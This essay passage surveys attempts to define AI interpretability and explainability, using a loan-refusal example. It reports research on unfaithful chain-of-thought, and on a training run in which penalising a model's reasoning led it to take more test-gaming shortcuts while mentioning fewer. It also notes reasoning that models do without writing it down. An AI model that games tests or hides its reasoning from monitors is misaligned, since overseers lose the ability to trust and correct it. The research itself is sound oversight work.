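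Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found systematic underreporting across more than 9,000 test cases. These rates are low but may be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models do.

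Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The addition example illustrates why it is neither, since the researchers learned how the network added without relying on anything it wrote, and what it wrote would have misled them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so a written account must leave things out to put it into a sequence of words. They found that, in some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful was faithful by other measures.

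They are right that an account can be true without being complete, but the hint test counts only omissions of a hint that changed the answer. Such a hint corresponds to the manager's expectation in Ana's case. If she asked why the bank refused her instead of approving her, an account that left out that expectation might contain nothing false and still fail to answer her question.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to write more. Their measure, faithful@k, records whether at least one of a model's k attempts mentions the hint. If each attempt had a 25 percent chance of mentioning it and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten did would be 94 percent. This is useful to an auditor who can run the model ten times and read everything, but Ana gets only one letter.

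### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers might try to improve a model's written reasoning by rewarding good reasoning and penalising bad, but this could change the text without changing the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a solution that scores well without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

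Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

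If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the change would then be new shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the model mention shortcuts far less and might have thought it had improved.

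Google's researchers compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning text caused the decline. This was a single comparison between small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

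Leaving a model's chain of thought alone may not be enough to keep it informative, because the model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A developer who reads the chain of thought then sees less of how the model reached its answer, even if what the model wrote is honest.

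### Three definitions applied to a language model

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, which fitted model C badly, fits a language model surprisingly well, because the model itself produces the details or reasons that make its functioning clear, in words it can adapt to its audience. The reply about carrying the one meets the definition if clarity is all that counts, but not if "its functioning" means what the network really did, because the reply describes a different procedure. The second reading is closer to what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wanted, and it makes a language model explainable for some answers, such as the square root, and not for others. The network's interpretability, in their passive sense, is low on either reading.

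Gilpin and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also requires accuracy. Self-explanations are easy to understand but often inaccurate. Traced circuits describe real steps, but only a fraction of them, and usually only a specialist can read them. By this definition, a large language model is not yet explainable as a whole, though researchers can explain parts of its behaviour, such as how it finds the capital of Texas. Gilpin and colleagues' warning about persuasive systems is also much more pressing for models that explain themselves fluently.

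Language models fare best under the classification by Doran and colleagues. By their definitions, a language model is opaque but also comprehensible, because it produces words along with its output. It even seems to reach their top category, the truly explainable system, without the separate reasoning engine and store of knowledge they proposed. It can draw on what it learned about lending to write an argument for why Ana's debts count against her.

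But such an argument may have had no effect on the refusal. A clerk can test this by running the model again with lower debts in Ana's application, then with the original debts but without the sentence about the branch manager. If only the second change gets her the loan, the paragraph about her debts is a poor explanation of the model's refusal, even though it is a good argument for refusing her.

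## Whether a single definition is possible

A large language model counts as explainable under some definitions and not under others, and no definition has won general acceptance. Some researchers doubt that any will. Lipton argues that "interpretability" names several different ideas, and Rudin holds that the right constraints on a model depend on the field that uses it. Neither view rules out defining the word. A researcher who agrees with Lipton can define each idea separately, and one who agrees with Rudin can write a general definition and specify the constraints separately for lending, medicine or physics. Any such definition also depends on what explanation and understanding are. Beisbart (2022) notes in *Philosophy of science at sea* that these are old questions in the philosophy of science.

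### Pursuing the goals without the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in 2020 and questioned whether people need the concept. She argued that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand still leaves "understand" to be defined. Pedeferri's summary of Krishnan's paper, *Against Interpretability* (2021), lists three things a person might need to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Until someone settles which of these matters, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few rules, makes a model interpretable.

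Krishnan adds that a causal account of a network may be the wrong kind of answer. She compares it to people explaining why they gave an answer by describing how their neurons are firing. The sums inside the 11-parameter network are such an account. They show how the network arrived at −0.1 for Ana, but not why a lender should turn down someone with her record.

She mainly argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that they can often pursue those goals directly. A regulator who suspects model C, the neural network with an attribution tool, of discrimination can compare its refusal rates for different groups without following its calculations, an option that someone thinking only about interpretability might overlook.

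The argument works less well for other goals. Ana may want to contest the refusal, and in the EU she can ask for the principles that the lender actually applied to her data. She can't learn from other people's refusal rates whether the network used a wrong figure for her debts. Some goals therefore include getting an account of the decision, so someone has to define what counts as one. Krishnan acknowledges that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

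### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that having other ways to reach these goals is no reason to stop defining interpretability. They think much of the confusion arises because researchers don't distinguish between explaining, understanding and interpreting. They take four kinds of explanation from the philosophy of science rather than inventing a new one for AI. The four ways to explain an event are to deduce it from general laws and particular facts, infer it from statistics, trace its causes, and describe the parts and activities of the mechanism behind it.

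None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. If a valid deduction explains an event, it does so whether it has three premises or three million. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity does not make a system less explainable.

Erasmus and colleagues apply deductive explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In a hospital, the network agreed with expert assessments 90 percent of the time. To explain by deduction why it classified an image as "dense", a person would list the input values, every weight and the rule for selecting the most probable category, and then derive the output. Erasmus and colleagues count this derivation as an explanation, even though few people could understand it.

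In their definition, people interpret an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. In Ana's case, the explanation might be the full arithmetic of the 11-parameter network, and someone can interpret it by telling her that she would have got the loan with about $500 less debt. Gambhir and colleagues propose the opposite order for physics, in which people first interpret a model and then explain it.

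Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of weights that nobody understands explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues answer that understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation, for example on their ability to grasp it. People can therefore have a correct explanation before they understand it, as is normal when learning. An explanation may need interpreting for some audiences, but it is still an explanation.

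*Explanation for Whom?* describes how a developer and a regulator can both read the same attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because an explanation also has to address the reader's question. Making the plot easier to read would not settle their disagreement.

Distinguishing explanation from understanding shows that the claim that accurate models are less explainable is about how hard they are to understand. But under this distinction, "explainable" no longer separates one model from another, since model A's three rules and model C's network are both explainable. When the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a refused customer a complex formula was not enough, it required what Erasmus and colleagues would call an interpretation.

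### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Another response to the vagueness is to replace understanding with a mathematical measure. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) ranks classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer a question about an output. For a given question, one class counts as more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier category of problem for that class. The paper considers only models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

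One of their questions is how few inputs would have to change to reverse an output. The lender, for example, approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both a home and a steady job. Ben has a guarantor but no home, so he would be refused if he lost the guarantor. Carla has all three, so she would be refused only after two changes, losing the guarantor and either the home or the job.

A linear model can make the same decisions by giving two points for a guarantor, one for a home and one for a job, and approving anyone with at least two points. Carla has all three, so she has four points. To find the smallest change that would lose her the loan, a program removes the facts worth the most points first. Without the guarantor she has two points and keeps the loan, and without the home as well she has one point and loses it. Sorting facts by weight is quick even when there are thousands.

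The question is also easy to answer for decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Barceló and colleagues study diagrams in which no path tests the same fact twice. A program works backwards from the end points, recording at each test the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite output. For both decision trees and these diagrams, the program runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

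Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with at least one layer between input and output. Nobody knows a method that always solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. With 100 inputs, there are about 17 trillion ways to change ten of them, and a program that checked a million per second would need about 200 days to check them all.

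The table shows their results for four questions. Every entry other than "polynomial" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast in all cases.

| Question about an output | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder than NP) |
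| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results largely support the common opinion that neural networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models. They don't show whether trees or linear models are more interpretable. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees an output is easier with linear models, while counting cases is easier with decision diagrams. Izza and colleagues can still shorten a tree's explanations quickly because their method stops when it can't remove any more conditions, even though a different set of conditions might be shorter.

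Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest-change question is also strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights have few digits and a further assumption from complexity theory holds.

The ranking does not consider whether a person can understand the model. It puts a tree with a million leaves in the same class as a tree with three questions, and an 11-parameter network in the same class as one with millions of parameters. It would also rank long lists of short rules no better than neural networks, although a person can read any one of the rules at a glance. Suppose each rule approves people with a certain combination of three facts, and everyone else is refused. To find out whether any change at all could lose an approved applicant the loan, a program has to look for a possible applicant whom no rule covers, and this problem is NP-complete.

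Barceló and colleagues tested whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with what researchers commonly believe about the subjective one. They don't claim that theirs is the right notion, and they accept that it leaves out the human side of interpretability. They acknowledge that they studied worst cases and single outputs, and that their ranking of models depends on which questions one picks.

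### Building the user into the definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include the user in the mathematics. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property as it was, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same. They propose that a model is interpretable to a particular user if it meets four conditions:

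- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and predicting from there must give the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information that its task requires.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean the same as the user's words for them.
- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

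Barbiero and colleagues consider it essential but not sufficient that the user can predict the outputs. Checking this case by case is also impractical, since there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. The other conditions reduce the number of cases and ensure that the user's terms and the model's refer to the same things.

A small fraud check illustrates structural invariance. It flags a loan application if exactly one of two documents, the applicant's form and the credit agency's file, mentions an earlier loan. Barbiero and colleagues discuss the same pattern, known as exclusive or, and imagine a student who can think only in weighted sums. If either mention alone adds enough points for a flag, both together add even more, so no weights will give the right answer when both documents mention the loan. They also imagine a researcher who can think in sums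 with a bend in them, such as

points = form + file − 2 × max(0, form + file − 1)

where "form" and "file" are 1 if that document mentions the loan and 0 if not. This gives one point when the documents disagree and none when they agree. The check therefore meets the condition for the researcher but not for the student.

A real student would probably understand "flag it if the documents disagree" straight away. Whether the rule counts as interpretable depends on how the user thinks. Barbiero and colleagues include the user in their definition, but they assume that somebody already knows how the user thinks, which only experiments with people can show. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes, which suggests that assumptions about users can easily be wrong.

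Barbiero and colleagues consider the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task to have a universal mathematical definition. They reply that three of their four conditions explicitly refer to the user, so the same definition can yield different results for different people. They also acknowledge that future research may require further conditions.

### A recipe for definitions

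In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) develop a related theory with three conditions. Their example is a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies, and limited time or computing power.

The model's terms must match the user's usage. If a change to an application makes the applicant more indebted in the user's judgement, the model's internal score for "indebted" must also rise, though the size of the rise doesn't matter.

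Only the shared concepts may affect the output. In symbols, f(g·z) = f(z) for every change g to an input z that leaves every concept score unchanged. If the concepts are debts, missed payments and years in the job, adding a sentence to the input about what the branch manager expects must not change the decision.

Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way that the user can follow. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the output f at any value c of a concept must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

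f(c) = ½ × [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

Ana's missed payments can illustrate this. The linear model from the loan example gives her 0.5 with no missed payments, −0.5 with one and −1.5 with two. The average of 0.5 and −1.5 is −0.5, so the model passes. The 11-parameter network gives her 2.9, −0.1 and −1.6 for the same counts. The average of 2.9 and −1.6 is 0.65, not −0.1, so the network fails, even though a person can work through its arithmetic in a couple of minutes.

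Model A also fails this test, because its output jumps from "approve" to "refuse" when debts pass 40 percent. For a user who thinks in thresholds, the theory's test is instead whether the output stays constant between them. Model A passes that test, but the linear model's score does not.

Barbiero and colleagues regard this dependence on the user as a strength. The user can be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. Different premises lead to a different but consistent theory, just as changing Euclid's postulates leads to different geometries. They therefore offer a single method for writing definitions more than a single definition, and this method is compatible with Rudin's view that interpretability varies from field to field.

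The recipe also gives researchers something to measure. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image in increasingly strong shades of red and had three models that handle images and text compare them. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. The models' concept of "red" therefore did not match the user's. The researchers also measured how much the predictions of Qwen2.5, a language model, depended on its written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all), the scores were consistently above 0.8. The measure covers only small changes around particular inputs, so the reasoning might still matter in other ways.

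#### What happens to the trade-off with accuracy

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They accept that a model restricted to shared concepts predicts worse if those concepts leave out something useful. They propose adding a residual, a separate part that uses the remaining information and that people can switch off. Language models built on their theory performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

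Suppose a bank adds a residual to its linear model, and the residual lowers Ana's score from −0.5 to −0.9 because of something in her spending records. If her debts fell from 45 to 35 percent of her income, the linear part would rise to 0.1, which would be enough for approval on its own, but her total would rise only to −0.3. Barbiero and colleagues suggest requiring that the residual not alter the effect of any concept. Ana could then still work out exactly how much lower debts would help, but not why the bank would still refuse her.

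The complete model also breaks the condition that only shared concepts may affect the output. The linear part remains interpretable, but the complete model decides Ana's application, so she still faces the trade-off.

### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, focus more on what people can do with interpretability than on what it is. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already asked researchers to make claims that experiments could refute. Orgad and colleagues also want the findings to be useful. They call interpretability research actionable if it guides decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that further a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. Barbiero and colleagues use "actionable" differently,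 for definitions that help engineers design and test models.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. "Remove these 300 mislabelled loans from the training data" is a concrete recommendation, unlike "this could inform lending policy". Validating it would mean retraining the model without those loans and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes. In a robot-learning study that Orgad and colleagues cite, researchers used a similar analysis to find harmful training examples and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

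Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. For example, adjusting a language model's internal features to make it refuse harmful requests should work better than rewriting the prompt or training the model a little more. On the AxBench benchmark, these simpler methods often steer models better. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

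This criterion makes the audience central, because researchers have to state who could act on a finding and how. A developer might need to know which training examples cause errors, while a loan officer needs reasons that relate to lending and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

It is less able to account for understanding that doesn't change what anyone does. If an auditor reads model A's rules, finds no fault and lets the bank use them as planned, the bank does what it would have done without the audit. Orgad and colleagues count better-calibrated trust as a benefit, which might cover this case, but their definition of an action does not clearly include it.

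The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that not every study needs to be actionable immediately, but that the field should keep track of what its findings make possible. Others argue that AI safety should be the only goal, and worry that the same findings could make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a criterion that includes both safety and performance.

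An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighting tool that would do this without describing the model's reasoning at all. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by listing faithfulness as a separate criterion. A bank that measured whether explanations improve its loan officers' decisions would need a different test to find out whether the explanations describe its model correctly.
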